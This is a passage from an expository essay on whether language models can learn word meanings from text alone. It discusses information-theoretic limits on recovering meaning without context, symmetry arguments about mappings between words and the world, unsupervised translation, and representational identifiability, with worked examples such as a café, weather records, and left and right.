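Speakers may repeat themselves because they expect listeners to miss things. If that caused the reversal, a version of the test that corrects for it should work in the original direction, but that version worked better in reverse. Merrill and colleagues think explanations are a more promising cause. People often state a conclusion after reasons that already entail it, because giving the reasons first makes the conclusion easier to take in. The researchers admit this account is incomplete, as it doesn't predict which constructions will go against the trend.

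The results could have other explanations. Language models tend to copy earlier text and may overestimate p(yy), which would distort the scores regardless of how people write. Entailed sentences may also share more words with the preceding sentence than unrelated sentences do, and a length baseline can't rule that out. The results are good evidence that sentence probabilities carry information about entailment, but not that they carry it in the way the theory describes.

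Some apparent redundancy follows rules that models can learn. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studies lists of alternatives in which people repeat an item even though the repetition seems unnecessary. Twelve language models generally repeated the item where people do and avoided repeating it in control sentences. A better theory of speakers would have to predict such cases, and might then also explain the reversed test.

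### Truth, constructions and the course of training

Semantic relations other than entailment might also affect which sentences follow which. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a text that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat. A model that tracks whether the text so far has been true can therefore predict the rest better.

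To test the mechanism, they trained a very small network on sequences of subject, attribute, subject, attribute, in which the attributes were either both correct or both random. The network memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps. Its internal activations did not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, it became less confident of the correct second attribute when the first was wrong. The larger model Llama3-8B behaved similarly. The right answer was about four and a half times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones.

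The evidence that real texts cluster in this way is weaker. It comes from news articles, where events labelled as not having happened occur together about twice as often as expected by chance. But an article can truthfully report that something did not happen. Also, in the small network's training, the "true" attribute is only the one that most often accompanies the subject. If nearly every text gave Rome as the capital of France, a network trained this way would put that claim on the true side.

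Other recent work suggests that relations of meaning take longer to learn than grammar. In "He can't boil an egg, let alone roast a duck", roasting a duck has to be harder than boiling an egg. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) found that models trained on roughly as much language as a person encounters learned where the phrase can occur but apparently nothing about its meaning. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) found that models with about 400 million parameters do learn the meaning of this family of expressions, though much later in training than the form. The earlier models therefore seem to have failed because they were too small or were trained on too little text, not because such meanings can't be learned from text.

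More training doesn't always help, however. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained models on artificial languages in which each context was followed by a single next word. Early in training, the models represented contexts with similar underlying properties in similar ways, although nothing in the individual examples pointed to those properties. With further training, this organisation disappeared, and the models grouped contexts only by their next word.

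### The same relations with different referents

According to a general theorem in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, a relation such as entailment can be recovered from the text distribution if and only if any two interpretations that differ on the relation give some text different probabilities. This holds for any kind of speaker, but the theorem doesn't provide a method for recovering the relation. It also treats two interpretations as equivalent whenever the same sentences stand in the relation under both, even if the interpretations differ on what the sentences describe.

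Wu and colleagues' logical language has a rival interpretation of this kind, in which "T" means false, "F" means true, "and" and "or" swap meanings, and "not" keeps its meaning. Every sentence then has the opposite truth value, so any two sentences that had the same value still do. For example, both sides of "(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)" are false under the original interpretation and true under the rival one. All 819 million training sequences are correct under both interpretations. A model could therefore judge every equivalence correctly even though nothing in its data settles whether "T" means true.

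Entailment rules out this rival, because exchanging true and false reverses the direction of every entailment, but it leaves others. In the town where "blick" means a north wind and "dax" a south wind, "The wind is blick" entails "The wind is not dax", and both entail that the wind is blowing. The same entailments hold in the town where the two meanings are swapped. A learner could get all of them right and still have to guess which wind is "blick".

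## How much of what a speaker means is lost without the context?

If somebody tells the learner that "blick" means a north wind, it can understand every wind record. In ordinary speech, though, people who know a language perfectly well can still fail to understand a sentence they come across on its own. A fluent reader who finds a note saying "Same again, please" can't tell what the writer ordered. In their August 2026 paper, Cheng and Cotterell measure how much meaning is lost when the context is missing and work out how well anyone could recover what speakers mean from their words alone.

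### Meaning, context and utterance

Cheng and Cotterell treat the speaker's intended meaning (M), the context (C) and the utterance (U) as random variables. The context is everything apart from the utterance, such as who is talking, what they can see and what they have already said. It affects both what the speaker wants to convey and which words the speaker chooses. In their model, the listener shares this context and uses it, together with the words, to infer the meaning. They acknowledge that real conversations are messier, because two people may not share all of the context and can ask each other questions.

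Imagine a café that sells coffee and tea, each hot or iced. Half the days are warm, and customers order the four drinks equally often. Everybody wants iced drinks on warm days and hot drinks on cold ones, so customers just say "coffee" or "tea", and the waiter, who knows the weather, always brings the right drink. An accountant who later reads the order slips knows English as well as the waiter does, but she doesn't know what the weather was, so she can't tell whether a "coffee" was hot or iced, and both are equally likely.

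Entropy measures a listener's uncertainty about what a speaker means. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, describe it as the average amount of information a listener needs to tell which meaning the speaker intended. Four equally likely meanings have an entropy of 2 bits, and two have an entropy of 1 bit. If nine in ten customers who ordered "coffee" meant iced and the rest meant hot, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, since guessing "iced" would usually be right.

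H(M | U) is the average entropy that remains once somebody knows the utterance, which is 1 bit for the accountant. Cheng and Cotterell split it into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first part is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both the words and the context. The second is the information the context adds to the words. In the café, the first part is 0 bits, because the waiter always understands, and the second is 1 bit. Cheng and Cotterell assume the first part is generally small in real languages too, since people mostly understand each other. If so, the context could clear up most of an outsider's uncertainty.

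There is a good reason for the second part to be large. A customer who said "iced coffee" on a hot day would be telling the waiter something the waiter already knew. Piantadosi and colleagues show that if context is informative about meaning, an efficient language must look ambiguous out of context. They draw the opposite conclusion from Noam Chomsky, who had cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication.

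### From uncertainty to a ceiling

Suppose the accountant guesses the drink on each slip and the waiter corrects her. He first says whether she is right. If she is wrong, he says which of the other drinks it was. On average, his corrections must carry at least as much information as she was missing. If p is the probability that her guess is right, and k is the number of possible meanings, it follows that

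H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(k − 1).

H₂(p) is the entropy of the waiter's yes or no, and log₂(k − 1) is the most information his second answer can carry. This is Fano's inequality, and *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains it in much the same way.

The accountant is missing 1 bit, and there are four drinks. If she were right 90 per cent of the time, the right-hand side of the inequality would be 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.58, or about 0.63, which is less than the 1 bit she is missing. The two sides are equal when she is right about 81 per cent of the time, so the inequality rules out anything better than that. In fact she will be right only half the time, because "coffee" means hot coffee as often as iced coffee, whichever she guesses.

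The ceiling is so high because it depends only on the number of missing bits and the number of meanings. Someone who gave one drink a probability of 81 per cent and each of the other three about 6 per cent would also be missing 1 bit, and would be right 81 per cent of the time. Fano's inequality gives the same ceiling in both cases, so the ceiling is valid but may be well above what anyone could achieve.

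Cheng and Cotterell's first theorem applies this ceiling to language models. A model computes its activations from the words in its input, so the ceiling holds for every *decoder* (any rule that maps those activations to a meaning).

### Invented languages, Mandarin and colours

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the theorem on six artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen words. Ten of the words always have the same meaning. The meaning of each of the other five depends on the context, and without it all ten meanings are equally likely. The languages differ in how often speakers use the ten unambiguous words, from never to always. For each language, they trained small networks on 10,000 examples of words paired with their correct meanings, and no network exceeded the theorem's upper limit.

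These languages are simple enough that we can compare the ceiling with the best possible score. Both are 10 per cent if speakers never use the clear words and 100 per cent if they always do. Between these extremes, the ceiling is higher than the best possible score. When speakers use the clear words 40 per cent of the time, for example, the ceiling is about 66 per cent, but the best possible score is 46 per cent (all of the clear cases and a tenth of the others).

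The next test used subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the listener can work it out, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?". Cheng and Cotterell selected 904,996 subtitles with exactly one pronoun, counting dropped ones, and treated the pronoun as the meaning to recover. Speakers had dropped it in 20.3 per cent of the subtitles. Cheng and Cotterell tested three language models and three vision-language models, which had also been trained on images. The models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Each model received only the words of a subtitle, and a small network was trained on labelled examples to predict the pronoun from the model's activations.

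A simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one, and otherwise guesses "I", is right 85 per cent of the time overall, but for only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns. The six models did little better than this rule. Training on images made little difference, which is unsurprising because a model trained on millions of photographs still hasn't been shown the scene in which an actor spoke a particular line.

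The ceiling in this test is hard to interpret. Cheng and Cotterell give it as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another, which would mean getting roughly two thirds of the dropped pronouns right. But they calculated it as if the decoder knew only which of twelve pronouns the speaker used, or that the speaker used none. The models read the whole sentence, which can contain other clues. For example, "have chewing gum?" is more likely to be about the listener than the speaker. The true ceiling for these models could therefore be higher, and a score of 0.95 would not have refuted the theorem. The more informative result is that the models barely beat a rule that ignores everything except the pronoun. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that viewers rely on what they see and what they know about the characters. They also acknowledge that larger models might do better, but they lacked the computing resources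 to test any.

What people call a colour depends on the alternatives. For *Colors in Context* (2017), Will Monroe and colleagues recruited 967 people to play a game in pairs. Both players saw the same three coloured squares, and one described a target square so that the other could click on it. *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (2021) gives an example from these games in which players described almost the same colour as "gray" in one set of squares and "purple" in another.

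Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener had clicked on the right square. They represented each colour as a point in a cube with sides of length 1, in which colours that look alike are close together. A decoder estimated the target from the description alone, and an estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the target. They put the ceiling on accuracy at 0.70, and all six models scored below that.

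This ceiling is better treated as an estimate than as a proven limit. Fano's inequality needs a finite number of meanings, so Cheng and Cotterell chose reference colours at least 0.4 apart and assigned every colour to the nearest one. They argue that an estimate within 0.2 of the target must have the same nearest reference colour. That is true if the target is itself a reference colour, but not in general. On a line with reference points at 0 and 0.4, a target at 0.19 is nearest the first point and an estimate of 0.21 is nearest the second, although they are only 0.02 apart. Scarlett and Cevher's version of the inequality avoids this problem by counting how many possible answers can lie within the tolerance of a single guess. If there are 1,000 equally likely shades and no guess is within the tolerance of more than 10, the listener is in effect choosing among 100.

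The calculation also requires an estimate of how uncertain the colour remains once the description is known. Cheng and Cotterell took this estimate from the errors of a trained classifier. A poor classifier would make the descriptions look less informative than they are, so the ceiling would be too low.

### Ambiguous words and an unknown code

In all of these tests, the decoder learned from examples labelled with the correct meanings, which a text-only learner never receives. The limits that Cheng and Cotterell describe therefore measure the ambiguity that remains even for someone who knows the *code* (how the language pairs words with meanings).

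Nissani's argument is about a learner that doesn't know which words match which concepts. He assumes a one-to-one match, so words are unambiguous to a member of the community, H(M | U) is 0, and the ceiling on decoding accuracy is 100 per cent. A perfect decoder therefore exists, but the learner can't identify it from text alone.

The two problems can occur separately or together. Suppose a learner has wind records from one of the two towns where "blick" and "dax" have opposite meanings, and also has slips from the café or from a rival café where "coffee" means tea and "tea" means coffee. If the learner has no reason to prefer either code, the best possible scores are:

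| | Knows the code and the context | Knows only the code | Has only the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind records | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Café orders | 100% | 50% | 25% |

Labelled examples would move a learner from the last column to the middle one, but no number of them would get the accountant above 50 per cent. Knowing the weather on each day would raise her score to 100 per cent. It would also raise the score of someone who didn't know which word meant coffee, but only from 25 per cent to 50.

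Cheng and Cotterell write that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn". The converse doesn't hold, because the activations of a model trained on the wind records can distinguish "blick" from "dax" perfectly even though the learner can't tell which wind each word refers to. So a high ceiling is no evidence that text alone is enough. Whether text alone is enough is also a separate question from emulation, since the accountant knows that "coffee" and "a coffee, please" are equivalent orders but can't say which drink they refer to.

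Futrell (2025), in *Language Learning as Codebreaking*, studies the opposite case to Cheng and Cotterell's. He assumes that a language gives every meaning its own form, so that someone who knows the code is never in doubt, and asks how quickly a learner could discover the code. On average, each utterance reveals

H(U | C) − H(M | C)

bits about it. The first term is how uncertain the learner is about what the speaker will say, and the second is how uncertain it is about what the speaker will mean.

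Suppose that nine days in ten are dry and that a learner knows this, but thinks "blick" is as likely to mean wet as dry. Without any further context, the learner's uncertainty is 1 bit about the first word and 0.47 bits about the weather, so hearing the word gives it 0.53 bits of information about the code. If dry and wet days were equally common, a word would give it no information about the code. Futrell compares this method to how Sherlock Holmes deciphers messages made of dancing figures, by matching the most common figure to E, the most common letter in English.

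Holmes could break the code because he already knew English. Similarly, Futrell's learner never observes what speakers mean, but it knows which meanings are likely. Futrell presents the result as an explanation of how a learner can work out meanings from forms alone. That explanation works for a child who can see the ball her father is probably talking about. A text-only model has no independent information about how often days are dry, so the result does not show that it could work out what the words mean.

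### What the surrounding text can supply

Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and their models read only one subtitle or one colour description at a time. Language models normally read much more than that. If T stands for the surrounding text and R for the rest of the context, the information that the context adds has two parts of its own:

I(M; C | U) = I(M; T | U) + I(M; R | U, T).

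A decoder that knows the code and reads the surrounding text loses only the last part. If the waiter had written "Another scorcher!" at the top of the day's slips, the accountant would have known the coffee was iced. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to later work, so their results don't show how large the last part is for books, articles or long conversations.

Probably much less of a speaker's meaning is lost in novels than in television subtitles, since a scriptwriter can rely on the picture. Readers can't feel the heat in a scene, so a novelist has to mention it or imply it, for example by having a character order an iced coffee. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Recovering Dropped Pronouns in Chinese Conversations via Modeling Their Referents*, give some reason to think that conversations contain more clues than single sentences. They trained a network to look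 for what a dropped pronoun refers to, and it recovered the pronouns better than earlier systems in three kinds of conversation.

In *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context*, Pimentel, Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2020) looked for signs that people adapt the surrounding words to make up for ambiguity. For example, "ruler" can mean a measuring stick or a monarch, but few readers would misunderstand "a ruthless ruler". In all 18 languages they studied, words with more varied meanings tended to be easier to predict from the words around them. When they counted dictionary senses instead, the pattern appeared in five of six languages. For the 18-language result, they used the representations of a language model, BERT, as a stand-in for meanings. This assumes that a word and its surroundings always determine what the word means, so the result can't show how often they fail to.

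Surrounding text also helps only a reader who understands it. A learner that doesn't know the language would have to decipher "Another scorcher!" before using it as context.

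## When does structure alone allow only one mapping?

A learner that knew enough about the weather could decipher the records of "blick" and "dax" as Holmes deciphered the dancing figures. Suppose it knows that two days in three are dry, and that one word means dry and the other wet, but not which is which. "Blick" makes up two thirds of the records, so it must mean dry.

The same method fails in a town where the weather stays as it is from one day to the next with probability 0.7, whether the day is dry or wet. Half the days are then dry, each word makes up half the records, and swapping the two meanings makes no difference to anything the learner can check. A single three-day record shows the contrast:

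| What the learner knows about the weather | Probability of "blick blick dax" if "blick" means dry | The same if "blick" means wet |
|---|---|---|
| A dry day follows a dry day with probability 0.7 and a wet day with probability 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Dry and wet days both persist with probability 0.7 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

### Symmetry and uniqueness

A mapping from words to things fits if the words are related to one another exactly as the things they stand for are. A mapping that fits is the only one exactly when the world's structure has no symmetry, meaning no way of matching the world with itself that preserves every relation and moves at least one thing. To see why, suppose two different mappings both fit. Going from each thing back to its word by the first mapping, and then from that word to a thing by the second, matches the world with itself and preserves every relation. Because the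 mappings differ, at least one thing moves, so this is a symmetry. Conversely, if the world has a symmetry, applying it after any mapping that fits gives a different mapping that fits equally well.

The learner also has to know which relation in the world corresponds to which relation among the words (here, that word order follows the order of the days). Otherwise, Newman's objection applies. In the example of the three animals, Ajax and Betty are cats and Chad chases only Ajax. Someone who knew what "cat" and "chases" meant could watch the animals and work out all three names. If Chad chased both cats, she could identify only Chad.

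Large, irregular structures rarely have symmetries. Suppose we toss a coin for every pair in a group of 100 people to decide whether they know each other. We can swap two people without changing the pattern only if they know exactly the same people among the other 98, and the probability of that is 1/2⁹⁸. There are 4,950 pairs, so the chance that we can swap even one pair is less than one in 10²⁵. In 1963, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that the share of such networks with any symmetry shrinks towards zero as the networks grow.

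But English was not generated at random. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) finds that, after allowing for how common each month's name is, how often two months appear near each other depends almost entirely on the interval between them. These statistics arrange the months in a circle. A circle of twelve has 12 possible starting points and 2 directions, so 24 mappings fit about equally well. Other words can reduce that number. For example, writers often mention 30 April but hardly ever 30 February. To use that clue, though, the learner also has to match the number words to the world.

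Even a unique fit can be wrong if people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Suppose the record keeper in the first town finds dry days dull and skips three out of four of them. "Blick" now makes up only a third of the entries, so a learner who knows that two in three days are dry will confidently conclude that it means wet.

### Left and right

Some symmetries hold for the whole world, not just a small part of it. One example is the symmetry between left and right, which makes it hard to explain the two words by radio to a being on a distant planet who understands the rest of English but can't see anything we see. Forman (1982), in *Parity*, asks how such a being would know which way to turn at the order "Right face!". The science writer Martin Gardner named this the Ozma problem, after an early search for radio signals from other planets.

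The words "left" and "right" are easy to tell apart in text, since most people write with their right hand and have their heart on the left. The being could learn all of this and still not know which side is which, because the same sentences would be true of a mirror image of the Earth where "left" referred to the other side.

The being could try an experiment, but until 1957 physicists believed that every law of nature worked the same way in a mirror. Feynman (1957) considers magnetism, where physicists use a right-hand rule to find the north pole of a coil. If the being used its left hand, it would get the poles the wrong way round. But it would use its left hand again to work out which way the magnet pushes a wire, and the two mistakes would cancel out, much as they do with a proxy function.

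Then Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues ran a test that the theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang had proposed. They cooled radioactive cobalt-60 in a strong magnetic field, which lined up its nuclei, and found that more electrons flew towards the magnet's north pole than away from it. This result identifies the north pole without mentioning hands. Feynman tells the being to stand a model of a man so that most of the electrons travel from foot to head, and then to send a current of electrons along a wire from the face to the back of the head. The wire will move to the left, where the heart goes.

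Feynman noted that the experiment would probably give the opposite result if the being and its cobalt were made of antimatter, and the heart would then end up on the wrong side. Although reflection alone was no longer a symmetry, reflection combined with exchanging matter and antimatter still seemed to be one. In 1964, James Cronin, Val Fitch and colleagues found that certain short-lived particles violate this combined symmetry too, so the being could use a further experiment to find out which kind of matter it was made of.

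In each case the being needs the cobalt or the particles themselves, not just sentences about them. Scientific American's *A Galactic Challenge* makes the same point about left and right in general: people can establish which is which only by appealing to an object or phenomenon they share. A learner with no laboratory could read everything physicists have written about parity and still have two ways to interpret "left".

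### Inverted colours

In 1689, John Locke suggested that a violet might produce in one person the experience that a marigold produces in another. Both would have learned to call the violet "blue", so Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference. But people also talk about how colours resemble and differ from one another, so the difference is undetectable only if colour experience has a symmetry, meaning that the experiences can be exchanged while preserving every similarity and difference among them.

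The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains why the simplest inversion of color experience would be detectable. This inversion replaces each hue with its opposite, swapping red with green and blue with yellow. But the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so a person with inverted experiences would say that vivid blue things look lighter than vivid yellow ones. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green, so she would fail to tell apart some bluish reds that look different to everyone else.

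The psychologist Stephen Palmer identified three colour swaps that avoid the problem with light yellows. One swaps red with green, another swaps blue with yellow and black with white, and the third does both. Smaller asymmetries still count against these swaps. For example, dark yellow looks brown, which seems a different colour from yellow, while dark blue still looks blue. An undetectable swap among the colours people normally see is therefore doubtful, though nobody has shown that every such asymmetry would affect what people say or do.

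These asymmetries could help the octopus, who knows where each colour word lies on three scales but not what the ends of the scales are. If the colours formed a perfect cube, he could rotate or reflect it in 48 ways, including leaving it unchanged. With a box of colour samples and a record of how similar people find them, he could use the asymmetries to choose among the 48, and might not need A to show him any examples.

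Philosophers who use inverted colours to argue about the mind often reply that their case doesn't depend on human vision. Sydney Shoemaker suggested that someone who saw only black, white and grey could have that scale reversed, and Ned Block imagined creatures whose colour vision lacks our asymmetries. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon disagree with both, arguing that every possible range of such qualities must be asymmetrical.

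Even if Hilbert and Kalderon are right, one possibility remains. As Sundström (2002), in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, puts the general idea, two people's experiences would have the same structure but different intrinsic qualities. Asymmetry prevents us from rearranging *our* colours unnoticed. It doesn't prevent someone from having experiences unlike any of ours in exactly the same lopsided arrangement. There would be only one way to match her experiences with ours, and it would still not tell us what hers were like. (Anyone who thinks that a colour experience is nothing more than a position in this arrangement will deny that there is anything left to know.)

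### Translation without parallel texts

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) studied how irregular a language has to be before someone can decipher it, because they hope to translate sperm whale calls into English without any example translations.

They assume that a correct translator exists, and picture a mermaid who is fluent in both languages. The learner has a list of candidate translators that includes the correct one, each of which gives different whale texts different translations. It also has a sample of whale texts, x₁ to xₘ, and a prior, ρ, which gives each English text a probability of being something a whale might say. Engineers could get such a prior by giving an English language model a description of whales' lives. The learner tries each candidate f on the whole sample and chooses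 the one that maximises

ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ)).

This is the maximum-likelihood translator. For the weather records there are two candidates, and in the first town "blick blick dax" has probability 0.14 under the correct one and 0.08 under the other. A 100-day record would typically favour the correct one by roughly 100 million to one. In the town where both kinds of day persist equally, no record of any length favours either candidate.

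Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two simplified kinds of language. In their *knowledge graph* model, each sentence states one fact, such as which animal eats which. Suppose a learner knows these facts in English: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, herring eat mysids (tiny crustaceans), and sharks eat sharks. It then finds three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd siarc eog" and "bwytaodd eog bennog". "Bwytaodd" appears in all three, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" means "shark". It then follows from the other two sentences that "eog" means "salmon" and "bennog" means "herring".

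Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, the Welsh text would describe a chain of three animals, which could equally be salmon, herring and mysids. Neither language's set of facts has a symmetry, but the shorter chain fits into the longer one in two places. So when the text covers only part of the world that the learner knows, a lack of symmetry is not enough to fix the mapping. The pattern in the text must also occur only once in the larger structure.

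In the full model, chance decides which facts hold. English has n animals with an average of d facts each, the other language mentions r of the animals, and α measures how well the two languages agree about the facts, from 0 for no connection to 1 for complete agreement. With 99 per cent probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m).

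More sentences reduce the second term but not the first. The first term reflects ambiguities that would remain even with unlimited data, such as several groups of three animals related in the same way, and only a richer set of facts or better agreement reduces it. If α falls by half, the language needs about four times as many facts per animal to keep the first term the same.

The *common nonsense* model includes no grammar. A random fraction α of all possible texts is nonsense that neither whales nor people would produce, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a sensible whale text into nonsense, and the learner can then reject it. Suppose α is a tenth and there are a billion candidate translators. The probability that a candidate mistranslates 250 texts in the sample without producing any nonsense is roughly 0.9²⁵⁰, or about one in 300 billion, so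 almost certainly all such candidates are rejected. The chosen translator therefore makes fewer than 250 mistakes whether the sample has 1,000 texts or a million. That could still be almost a quarter of 1,000 texts, but it is less than 0.025 per cent of a million.

The general bound on the error is a constant times

log(number of candidates) / (α × the number of different texts available),

where the number available can't exceed either the sample or the total number of texts in the language. Richer languages are therefore easier to translate, provided that describing the translator takes far less information than describing the language. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general.

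They tested both results on artificial languages and don't present either as a realistic model of English or whale communication. The randomness of these languages matters because random facts seldom form the regular patterns that create ambiguity. A language used mostly to talk about months, compass points, and left and right would have more ambiguities than its size suggests.

The more basic limit is that the learner translates into a language somebody already understands. It has information about which English texts are plausible, and it succeeds if it produces the English that the mermaid would have produced. With luck, the octopus could learn in this way to translate between the languages on two cables and still not know what the messages in either language were about. Goldwasser and colleagues end with a puzzle about two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the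 conversation natural.

### When two models make the same predictions

Suppose two separately trained language models give the same probability to every possible next word. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under a condition most language models should meet, their final internal representations must also match, except for a linear transformation such as a rotation or a stretch.

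Their proof covers models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, that turn the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x) and have another list g(y) for each possible next word. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. For any two words a and b, it follows that

log P(a | x) − log P(b | x) = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)).

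A second model with the same probabilities has the same left-hand side, so its lists must give the same number on the right. Each pair of words gives one such equation. If the vocabulary supplies as many independent equations as f(x) has entries, we can solve them to get f′(x) = A f(x), where the invertible matrix A is the same for every text. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 words and word fragments, far more than the number of entries in its lists.

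The weather records need only one entry. With natural logarithms, the left-hand side is 0.85 after "blick" and 0.41 after "dax". One model might represent the two words by these numbers, and another by −0.42 and −0.20, the same numbers multiplied by −½. A model trained in the shop town must satisfy the same equations. The theorem therefore guarantees that a weather model and a shop model have matching representations, although their texts are about different things.

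*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the condition on the vocabulary and allows the two models' lists to have different lengths. Then only the parts of the representations that affect the predictions have to match. The paper also shows that, under suitable conditions, certain regularities hold either in every model with a given set of predictions or in none. One such regularity is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

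Real models never agree exactly, and near agreement guarantees much less than exact agreement does. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure, but whose representations are far from a linear match. This is possible because the divergence gives little weight to very improbable words, but the equation above uses the logarithms of their probabilities, so a change from one in a million to one in a billion has a large effect.

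Comparing the models' *logits*, the scores f(x)·g(y), works better. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that representations must be similar if the logits are close enough. A small divergence also guarantees this if every word has probability at least τ, but the squared distance between the logits can still be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 possible words, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million and the guarantee is practically useless.

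Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to a model's earlier layers, where the match is only approximate. They also distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A representation has *statistical* identifiability if training always produces the same one, up to some simple transformation. It has *structural* identifiability if it also matches the hidden factors that produced the data. Proving structural identifiability requires further assumptions about how the world produced the data, and even then some choices remain open. In their example, a model could record an object's horizontal position equally well from left to right or from right to left.

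### One mapping for each world

Irregularity can leave only one possible mapping between two given structures, though whether real texts and images are irregular enough has to be measured. But a text-only learner starts with only one of the two structures, the text. If it also receives a full description of the weather in the first town, labelled as such, it will conclude that "blick" can only mean a dry day, but if it receives the shopkeeper's habits instead, it will conclude with equal certainty that "blick" can only mean an open shop. Longer and more varied records would reduce the possible mappings onto the weather and onto the shop until each had exactly one. As long as the two follow the same pattern, however, the learner cannot work out from any record which of them it describes.

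## Have text models been matched to images and other languages without labels?

Researchers can test whether real texts and images are irregular enough to leave only one mapping. They give a program two collections, such as the words of two languages, without the list of which items correspond, and then score its answers against that list.

### Matching two clouds of points

A language model represents each word by a *vector*, a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. If we read the lists as coordinates, a vocabulary becomes a cloud of points in which "cat" lies near "dog" and far from "aeroplane". A vision model produces a similar cloud for images. The axes of the two clouds are unrelated, so comparing a word's numbers directly with an image's is useless, but a program can compare the distances between points in one cloud with those in the other.

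Suppose a language model puts "cat" and "dog" 2 units apart, "cat" and "aeroplane" 7, and "dog" and "aeroplane" 6. A vision model, given three unlabelled piles of photographs, puts piles A and B 6.1 units apart, A and C 2.2, and B and C 6.9. A program can score each of the six possible matchings by adding up the squared differences between the distances. If C is "cat", A is "dog" and B is "aeroplane", the score is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06. Swapping "cat" and "dog" raises it to 1.66, and the other four matchings all score over 30. The program can tell the cats from the dogs only because dogs are slightly closer to aeroplanes in both models. If cats and dogs were equally close to aeroplanes, the structure would be symmetric and the program would have to guess which pile was which.

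A whole vocabulary has far too many possible matchings to try them all. Programs usually look for a rotation or reflection that lays one cloud of points on top of the other, since rotating or reflecting a cloud leaves the distances inside it unchanged. This is hard when we know neither the correct pairs nor the rotation. If we knew the pairs, a standard formula (the Procrustes solution) would give the best rotation, and we could find the pairs from a known rotation by seeing which points end up close together.

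### Translating words without a dictionary

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) represented each word as a vector of 300 numbers, learned separately from each language's Wikipedia. They then trained two programs against each other. One rotated the English vectors, and the other tried to tell the rotated vectors from, say, the Italian ones. The first kept adjusting its rotation to make this harder. The researchers then took common words from the two languages that were each other's nearest neighbours, treated these pairs as a provisional dictionary and used it to calculate a better rotation. They also corrected for "hubs", words that lie close to so many others that they would otherwise be chosen as the translation of many unrelated words.

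In the test, the program translated 1,500 words in each direction, choosing each translation from 200,000 candidates. The table shows the percentage of English words it translated correctly, next to the percentage for a rotation calculated from a 5,000-word dictionary.

| From English to | No known pairs | 5,000-word dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| French | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| German | 74.0 | 73.5 |
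| Russian | 44.0 | 51.7 |
| Chinese | 32.5 | 42.7 |
| Esperanto | 28.2 | 29.3 |

The method was unreliable. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried it on other languages and got 47 per cent accuracy for Polish and 33 per cent for Turkish, but less than 0.1 per cent for Finnish, Estonian and Greek. About one run in ten did as well on those three as on Turkish. Using a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words didn't help. Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related, could still be matched with each other with about 30 per cent accuracy.

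Even English and Spanish failed to match in some conditions. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the English and Spanish texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, or when the researchers made the two sets of vectors with different algorithms. Word meanings can't explain the second failure, because the same languages matched well when one algorithm processed both. So a failed match is weak evidence that two vocabularies are structured differently. But Søgaard and colleagues did find structural differences. They took ten samples of common English nouns with their Spanish translations and linked each noun to its nearest neighbours. The two patterns of links were identical in only one sample.

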